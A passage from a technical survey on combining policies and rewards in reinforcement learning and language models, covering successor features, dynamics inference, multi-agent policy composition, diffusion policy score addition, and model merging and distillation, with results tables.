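The universal approximator trained on the same four environments but had no input for the dynamics, and its predictions were best near the average slip probability. The comparison with the two restricted versions is less even, since each trained on only two environments. In a grid this small, a gap of seven percentage points is less than one square. The agents also received the transition features and the true reward and dynamics weights in these tests. In a further test, they had to estimate the weights from experience. Robust successor features adapted within 50 steps in all the new environments, while the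 universal approximator did so only in some.

### Inferring the dynamics from a short recording

Pre-trained controllers have another problem if their training data come from several environments. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that forward-backward representations, which predict future states with pairs of learned vectors, average over the different dynamics. If half of the data came from a world where M always works and half from one where it always fails, the predicted features for the policy that takes M would be (0.4, 0.4), which is wrong in both worlds. The agent would then choose L or R even where M always works, and earn 0.5 instead of 0.8.

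The first remedy, Belief-FB, adds a network that takes a short, reward-free recording of random behaviour in the current environment and summarises the dynamics in a vector h. Only the forward vectors, which predict where a policy goes, depend on h; making the backward vectors depend on it too worsened the results. The backward vectors determine a task's vector, so that vector stays the same across environments and only the predictions change. The second method, Rotation-FB, also draws its training vectors from a region around h, so that policies for different dynamics interfere less.

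The table gives the results under dynamics that were absent from training. The ant's score is its return for walking forwards.

| Method | Four rooms with moved walls and doors | Random mazes | Ant in wind | Robot arm with low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward-backward | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| Given a label for each training environment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
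| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The labelled version did very well in the environments it had trained on, scoring 0.90 in the four rooms and 780 for the ant. Its failure elsewhere suggests that the agent has to recognise how environments resemble one another, which it cannot do from a label. "Zero-shot" is also a weaker claim here than before, because the agent needs a recording from the new environment. In the four rooms and the mazes, results were poor when the recording was shorter than one episode of 100 steps. The tests used goals such as reaching a location or walking forwards, so they do not show how well the agent handles mixtures of tasks when the dynamics change.

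In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, built on BFM-Zero. They varied wind and gravity in simulation and measured the average error in joint positions while the robot followed recorded movements. A controller trained across the varied conditions had an error of 132.7, compared with 117.2 for one trained without variation. Inferring the dynamics from recent experience reduced the first controller's error to 121.5. Outside the training range, the errors were 194.7 without varied training, 151.6 with it, and 145.9 when inference was added. Most of the robustness to new conditions therefore came from varied training, and inference mainly recovered the precision lost through that training.

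Inferring the dynamics does not require a reward. Grigsby and colleagues also gave the inferred dynamics to agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a grid world, and those agents improved too. A cloned policy could take the same input if its demonstrations came from several environments.

Another option is to leave the controller as it is and search for a better vector. Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg load to the torso of their real humanoid and had it stand on one leg. With the original vector, it lost stability and hit something within 5 seconds. They then tried many vectors, moving towards the more successful ones, and found one that kept the robot balanced for over 15 seconds. Like other vectors found by searching, this one could give the wrong mixture when added to another task's vector.

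### When teammates also change

Each agent in a team is part of the other agents' environment, so if every agent combines its stored policies for a new task, each agent changes the dynamics that the others face. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that the GPI guarantee can then fail even if all the stored values were correct and each agent's reward depends only on its own action.

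The counterexample has two agents and two stages. Each agent chooses X or Y at each stage, and the second-stage rewards depend on whether the agents' first-stage choices matched. The team's goal is to maximize the total reward.

| Stage | Agent 1: X or Y | Agent 2: X or Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33 or 48 | 56 or 94 |
| Second, if the first choices matched | 36 or 60 | 119 or 84 |
| Second, if they differed | 101 or 27 | 59 or 34 |

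In the best stored team policy, agent 1 starts with X and agent 2 with Y, and both then choose X. The total is 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. Each agent now applies GPI to its own values, assuming that its teammate will follow a stored policy:

- Agent 1 expects 33 + 101 = 134 from X and 48 + 36 = 84 from Y, so it keeps X.
- Agent 2 expects 94 + 59 = 153 from Y and 56 + 119 = 175 from X, so it switches to X.

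The first choices now match. Agent 2 gets the 175 it expected, a gain of 22, but Agent 1 can get only 60 at the second stage instead of 101, a loss of 41. The team's total falls to 268. This breaks the guarantee of matching the best stored policy, but 268 is still more than the 213 the other stored policy is worth. Zhao and Li's abstract describes such results as worse than every stored policy, which is not the case in this example.

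Zhao and Li attribute the failure to agent 1's outdated prediction. Agent 2's calculation also leaves out the effect on agent 1. If each agent valued its actions by the team's total reward, agent 1 would switch to Y, agent 2 would keep Y, and the team would reach the best possible total of 321. This would not always work, because two agents may each make a change that helps only if the other does not change, such as taking the same shortcut.

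A central controller that applies GPI to joint actions also gets 321 here, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Alternatively, the whole team can switch together to whichever stored team policy has the highest value. This approach has a guarantee, and no agent faces an unfamiliar teammate, but the team cannot combine one agent's part of a policy with another agent's part of a different one.

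Zhao and Li tested both rules on a 5 × 5 grid where two agents competed for the same area. They varied the probability that agents heading for the same square would collide.

| Collision probability | Separate choices | Switching together | Learned selector | Retrained for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 30.3 |

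With five agents and certain collisions, separate choices gave −37.0, compared with 47.3 for switching together. When the agents' preferred areas differed, separate choices were much better. With two agents, they gave about 38, compared with 23 for switching together.

Part of this collapse came from a collision penalty that was not among the reward features, so no stored prediction could include it. For the same reason, the return from switching together fell to 7.1 once the library contained a policy that sent both agents to the contested area, although another stored policy was worth 31.2. The safe rule is therefore safe only if the features cover everything the reward depends on.

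The learned selector in the table is Zhao and Li's own method. One network predicts each agent's successor features from its own policy and its teammates' task weights. A second network chooses which stored policy each agent should follow in the current state. Before deployment, this second network learns from the full reward, including collisions, on a range of tasks, much as the option keyboard learns its controls. New mixtures then need no further training.

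They also simulated traffic signals at 196 intersections in Manhattan, each with its own weights for queues, waiting, pressure and speed. The selector got 483 vehicles to their destinations, compared with 337 for separate choices and 352 for switching together, and reduced the average wait from about 8.5 seconds to 5.5. The two simpler rules performed similarly here, so separate choices do not always fail badly when agents affect one another.

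Opponents weaken the guarantee further. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adapts GPI to turn-based, zero-sum games for two players. The agent assumes the opponent's worst reply and the lowest value among its own stored policies. The resulting bound ensures only that the agent does no worse than its worst stored policy, apart from estimation error, whereas single-agent GPI matches the best.

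## Combining policies without a reward

The fourth premise in the case for rewards is that policies do not combine as well as rewards do, and a simple example seems to prove it. A robot is heading straight for a rock. A policy copied from one demonstrator steers 30° left, and a policy copied from another steers 30° right. Averaging the two actions drives the robot straight into the rock, which neither demonstrator would do.

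The example shows only that averaging actions is a bad rule. A better rule can use the information in a policy's probabilities about its second and third choices.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Averaging soft action values, as Haarnoja and colleagues do, amounts to multiplying the two policies' probabilities. One can apply the same rule to cloned policies, without any action values. With a weight of b on task A, the combined policy is

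π(a|s) ∝ π_A(a|s)^b × π_B(a|s)^(1−b)

where ∝ means that one still has to rescale the products so that they add up to 1. In terms of logarithms, the rule takes a weighted average of the two policies' log-probabilities.

At the second junction of the two-step example, with a temperature of 0.1, each task's demonstrator takes m 27% of the time, so following one of the two cloned policies at random would give m at the same rate. Multiplying the two policies with equal weights raises this to 94%, because each demonstrator almost never takes the other's favourite action. A soft-optimal agent rewarded for the equal mixture would choose m exactly as often, so the two cloned policies are enough at this junction.

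Urain, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule to make a seven-joint robot arm reach a target without hitting obstacles. Standard controllers compute one acceleration towards the target and others away from the obstacles, then add them, but the accelerations can cancel out or make the arm oscillate. Urain and colleagues instead searched for the acceleration with the highest product of the policies' probabilities. With one or three obstacles, all the methods succeeded almost every time. In a cage-like arrangement of obstacles, the product rule succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts, compared with 55 and 43 for two controllers that add accelerations. In a harder cage, it succeeded in 46, compared with 5 and 4. The policies were handwritten and each controller used its own versions, so multiplication may not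 explain the whole difference.

Multiplying policies also works only if their distributions have the right shape. If both steering policies are bell curves of equal width, centred on 30° left and 30° right, their product is a narrower bell curve centred on the rock. Urain and colleagues show that adding accelerations is equivalent to multiplying bell curves in this way. Their own policy for avoiding obstacles instead rules out accelerations that would bring the arm too close to one and treats all others as equally good, so the policy for reaching the target determines the choice among them.

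The product is exact for a single choice, but over several steps it is too optimistic in the same way as averaged action values. At the first junction of the two-step example, the product takes M 97% of the time, close to the correct 91%. If m's features are only (0.1, 0.1), the product still takes M 96% of the time, although the correct figure is 38%. Urain and colleagues prove that the error grows with the number of steps, and they expect worse performance on tasks that need long-range planning.

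### Adding scores in diffusion policies

Rescaling a product of probabilities is easy with three actions but difficult with continuous ones, because it involves every possible movement of the robot. Diffusion policies avoid this step. They start from random numbers and gradually remove noise to produce an action. At each step, a neural network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the action. The score gives the direction in which a small change to the action would increase its probability fastest.

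The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score of a product of two policies is the sum of their scores. The rescaling constant does not depend on the action, so its gradient is zero. Adding the two networks' outputs at every step therefore samples actions approximately from the product. The result is approximate because the networks estimate scores for noisy actions, and adding noise to a product gives a different distribution from multiplying two noisy distributions.

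Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Diffusion Policies*, use this property to handle combinations that nobody has demonstrated. They describe a task by factors z₁ to z_K, which in drone racing might include the track and the size of the gates. Their central assumption is that the factors are approximately independent given the observation o and the action a. For example, a planned flight's route shows which track it belongs to, and its speed shows how narrow the gates are, so someone who has seen the plan learns little more about the gates from being told the track.

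By Bayes' rule, the score for a full task is the score without any task information plus the gradient of log p(z₁, …, z_K | a, o). If the factors are independent given a and o, this logarithm splits into one term per factor, which gives

s(a | o, z₁, …, z_K) ≈ s(a | o) + Σ [s(a | o, zᵢ) − s(a | o)], with the sum over the K factors

Each bracket is the correction for one factor. Without subtracting s(a | o), behaviour that all tasks share, such as staying in the air, would count once for every factor.

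To measure how far the assumption fails, the paper defines the interaction

g = log [p(z₁, …, z_K | a, o) / (p(z₁ | a, o) × … × p(z_K | a, o))]

which is 0 if the factors are independent. The error in the additive formula is exactly the gradient of g with respect to the action. Suppose that g always lies between −G and G, and that its curvature is at most M. If g has slope u at some point, then moving a distance t uphill raises it by at least tu − Mt²/2. The rise cannot exceed 2G, so u is at most 2G/t + Mt/2. Choosing t = 2√(G/M) gives the tightest limit, so the error is at most 2√(GM).

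The bound covers every combination of factor values, including those absent from training. Each correction involves only one factor, so the training tasks need to include each factor value at least once. The number of tasks required therefore grows with the total number of factor values. With four factors of ten values each, that total is 40, while demonstrating every combination would take 10,000 tasks. The theorem does not specify how many demonstrations each task needs.

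Mitra and colleagues learn the separate corrections by training a single network and hiding each factor from it at random 10% of the time. This factor dropout teaches the network to estimate scores with all, some or none of the factors given.

### Drone racing on unseen combinations

The main test used a simulated drone, eight tracks and three gate sizes. Twenty of the 24 combinations of track and gate size were feasible. The experimenters trained on 14 of these and held out the other six, which had 30 gates in total.

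| Policy | Held-out gates passed |
|---|---|
| No information about the task | 3 of 30 |
| Twelve separate networks, corrections added | 3 of 30 |
| One network with factor dropout, corrections added | 26 of 30 |
| One network with factor dropout, both factors given together | 29 of 30 |
| One network without dropout, both factors given together | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on the held-out tasks too | 30 of 30 |

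Adding the corrections from one shared network produced a policy that passed 87% of the gates, compared with 100% for the policy trained on those tasks. When the corrections came from separately trained networks, the combined policy passed only 10%, although those networks passed 78% of the gates on their own training tasks. Separate networks differ from a shared one in several ways, including how much data each receives, so this comparison does not identify the cause of the failure. The result still suggests that adding the outputs of independently trained policies is much less reliable than the formula implies.

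Neither dropout nor addition was necessary with this much training data, since an ordinary network that received both factors together passed 29 gates. Dropout helped when the experimenters trained on only eight tasks, which still included every track and gate size. With dropout, the network passed 36–50% of the gates on the remaining tasks, compared with 3–16% without it. These ranges cover two sets of training tasks and two random seeds. When the experimenters added the drone's speed as a third factor and trained on eight of 60 tasks, the network passed 25–32% of the gates on the remaining tasks with dropout and 5–11% without it.

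In these sparse tests, the drone passed 21 to 29 of 58 gates when the network received all the factors together, but 13 or 14 when the corrections were added instead. For two factors, the sum uses three estimated scores, so its error can be up to three times as large. The additive formula still helps to explain why so few training tasks might be enough.

Mitra and colleagues also deliberately broke the independence assumption. They changed the demonstrator's speed by an amount that depended jointly on gate size and track curvature. As they strengthened this interaction, the success rate with added corrections fell from 87% to 37%, mostly at the strongest level. The same network still passed 101 of the 104 gates when it received both factors together.

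The results count against the fourth premise, because a policy handled unseen combinations without anyone inferring a reward, but they do not cover every kind of combination. Each demonstration already paired a track with a gate size, so the network was trained on examples of combinations. The two factors also do not compete as two goals can, since a drone can fit through a narrow gate without skipping part of the track. Combining behaviors is harder for an agent that has seen one demonstrator collect red coins and another collect green ones.

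### Combining policies for the same task

Separately trained diffusion policies combine well if they have all learned the same task. General Policy Composition, the method in *Compose Your Policies!* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), takes a weighted average of two policies' scores, w × s₁ + (1 − w) × s₂. It then runs the robot with different values of w, typically in steps of 0.1, and keeps the value with the highest success rate.

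Averaging two policies is like averaging two imperfect measurements. If the policies make different errors, the errors partly cancel out. Cao, Huang and colleagues prove that some average has a mean squared error no larger than that of the better policy. This is partly trivial, because a weight of 0 or 1 selects one of the policies, but the best average is strictly better in most cases.

On two standard sets of simulated manipulation tasks, combining two policies raised the success rate by at most 7.55 percentage points over the better one, from 78.84% to 86.39%. On a set of two-armed tasks, the gain was up to 7 points. In one pair, a policy that used camera images succeeded 46% of the time and one that used three-dimensional point clouds succeeded 65% of the time, while the combined policy succeeded 70% of the time. On a real robot, the combined policy placed bottles correctly in 13 of 20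 attempts, compared with 7 and 11 for the separate policies. Each simulated success rate comes from 100 or 200 attempts per task, so chance can shift it by several points. Choosing the best of several weights therefore tends to exaggerate small gains, which new attempts would need to confirm.

The method works poorly when one of the policies is bad. An earlier version appears in Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Modality-Composable Diffusion Policy via Inference-Time Distribution-Level Composition*. In its cup-placing task, combining policies with success rates of 42% and 62% raised success to 86%. In its hammering task, one policy succeeded 76% of the time and the other never did. Giving the failing policy a weight of 0.1 reduced success to 61%, and weighting the two equally reduced it to 12%.

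Cao, Huang and colleagues also tried logical operators. Their "and" adjusts the weights at every step so that the policies give the action the same probability, and their "or" favours whichever policy gives the action a higher probability. One pair of policies averaged 39% and 30% alone, 65% with "and", and 64% with "or". The two operators gave nearly the same result because both policies were attempting the same task, so either operator specified the same goal.

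General Policy Composition therefore improves performance on known tasks more than it enables new ones. It is also not entirely reward-free, because choosing w requires measuring success, and a new mixture of tasks would need its own definition of success.

### Multiplying the outputs of language models

Language models allow a more direct test. A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless can train it on a mixture of two rewards, or train one model on each reward and combine the models. Both methods use the same rewards in training, so comparing them tests whether to combine rewards or models, not whether a reward is needed.

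Developers usually penalise a model in training for moving too far from a reference model, the version that existed before reinforcement learning. With the standard penalty, which has a strength of β, the best model for reward R_A gives response y to prompt x with probability

π_A(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(R_A(x, y)/β)

The same holds for R_B. Multiplying the two models as before gives

π_A(y|x)^b × π_B(y|x)^(1−b) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp((bR_A(x, y) + (1 − b)R_B(x, y))/β)

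which is the best model for the mixed reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive this result for a broad family of penalties. A developer can therefore mix the goals without retraining and without access to either reward. The models must have the same β, which acts as a temperature. If they don't, the model with the smaller β gets too much weight.

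The penalty is essential, as an example with four possible responses shows. The first response earns 1 on reward A and −1 on reward B, and the second earns −1 on A and 1 on B. Of the other two, one earns ½ on both rewards and the other earns 0 on both. Without a penalty, the best model for A always gives the first response and the best model for B always gives the second. The best response for an equal mixture of the rewards is the one that earns ½ on both, but the two models behave the same way whichever response that is. Shi and colleagues use this example to prove that no rule based on the models alone can always find the best mixture. With the penalty, both models still give the other two responses some of the time, and how often they give each one shows which is the better compromise.

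The formula applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so in practice the method multiplies the models' probabilities for each next token. This can give too much probability to an opening that each model would continue well in its own way, even if no single continuation suits them all. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower performance.

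In tests with LLaMA2-7B, the product generally gave better trade-offs between the quality and faithfulness of summaries than training on mixed rewards. Training on mixed rewards was better for a chatbot that had to be both harmless and humorous. Another test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. With equal weights, the combination scored 55.7 on a reasoning benchmark, where the best of the three models scored 49.4. On a coding benchmark it scored 22.0, below all three. Raising the coding model's weight to 0.75 increased the coding score to 45.1, above the 41.7 that the coding model scored alone.

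### Averaging the parameters of language models

Multiplying outputs requires running every model for every token. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) avoid this by averaging the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into a single model of the original size. This method needs one training run per reward, whereas training on mixed rewards needs one for every mixture that someone might want.

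Averaging parameters works because all the models start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it. For models this close together, averaging the parameters has roughly the same effect as averaging the outputs. Parameter averaging fails for models trained from scratch.

Rame and colleagues compared averaging parameters with training on mixed rewards, using summaries written by LLaMA-7B and separate rewards for completeness and factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's range of trade-offs and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news articles, averaging parameters gave an area of 0.367, about 8% larger than the 0.340 from training on mixed rewards. On Reddit posts, it gave 1.176, about 1% smaller than the 1.186 from training on mixed rewards.

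Shi and colleagues found that multiplying outputs earned 12.8% more reward than averaging parameters when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had equal weights. They also proved that averaging parameters cannot always produce the best model for a mixture. The difference between the methods was clearest when the researchers gave harmlessness a negative weight. Multiplying outputs then produced fluent harmful answers, while the averaged model repeated a single word.

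Later merging methods try to remove conflicts between the models before averaging them. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with training one model on a mixture of preference data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table shows the average relative improvement over the original model across the three goals.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
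|---|---|---|
| Best mixture of training data | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60% | −0.16% |
| Best earlier merging method | 13.00% | 2.45% |
| Yang and colleagues' merging method | 14.97% | 3.36% |

On both models, the best merging methods beat the best data mixture, but a developer would have had to know which method to choose. Only three of the twelve earlier methods beat it on Llama and only three on Mistral, with just one doing so on both. The average gains were also uneven across goals. On Llama, most of the gain for Yang and colleagues' method came from harmlessness, which improved by 35%, while the best data mixture did slightly better on helpfulness.

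### Specialists that have drifted apart

Model developers in 2026 often train specialist models for mathematics, coding and other skills, then combine them into one model. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for this. Reinforcement learning on all the skills at once produces competing updates that have to be reconciled, and training on one skill after another makes the result depend on the order of the skills.

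Averaging parameters works less well for these specialists, because long separate training moves them far from their common starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined six such specialists and measured how much of their average improvement the combined model kept. A plain average of the parameters kept 24.1%, and the best merging method kept 42.3%.

The alternative is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A student model writes a response to a prompt, a specialist gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The basic version kept only 30.0% of the improvement, less than the best merging method, but an improved version kept 97.0%. The improved version started from the averaged model, concentrated on prompts that the specialist handled better than the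 original model, and gave each specialist equal weight. It also used a frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher to limit how far the student drifted. Liang and colleagues did not compare these ways of combining specialists with training one model on all six rewards.

*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) explains that the specialists can be merged or distilled because they share a base model, and therefore an architecture and a vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven specialists with the rewards switched off, so at that stage the student learns only from other policies.

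These systems collect skills more than they mix goals. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), each prompt goes to exactly one of twelve specialists, so the student learns mathematics on mathematical prompts and coding on coding prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines an expert in reasoning and computer tasks with an expert in helpfulness and safety, and again the type of task determines the teacher. The student never has to balance two teachers' goals on a single prompt, although habits it learns on one kind of prompt can carry over to another.

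Scale is still a problem in this setting. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that feedback from an instruction-following specialist varied several times more than feedback from a mathematics specialist, and so dominated the student's training. The student gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage and did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. To correct this, the paper divides each specialist's feedback by its measured spread. As with inferred rewards, this scaling is a convention and doesn't measure how much anyone values each skill.

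### What each route assumes

Multiplying the action probabilities of two policies can produce a compromise action m only if both policies already give m some probability, even a small one. An agent with correct rewards for m can instead add those rewards and find that m is the best compromise, even if no earlier policy ever chose it. This advantage is smaller when the rewards are learned from demonstrations that never include m.

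A product of policies does no planning of its own, so it also relies on good choices at each step adding up to a good result. Optimising a combined reward takes later steps into account, but it requires planning, training or stored predictions.

Multiplying policies requires a common set of actions, or a common vocabulary for language models. Averaging their parameters also requires the same architecture and a shared starting point. Two reward functions can be combined even if one is a neural network and the other is a few lines of code, as long as both can score the same behaviour in comparable units.

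Combining learned rewards assumes that they remain accurate for behaviour unlike anything used to learn them. An agent that optimises their sum may find behaviour that both reward models mistakenly score highly. A product of policies is less prone to this problem because it gives a low probability to anything that either policy would rarely do. For the same reason, it misses good compromises that neither policy has learned.
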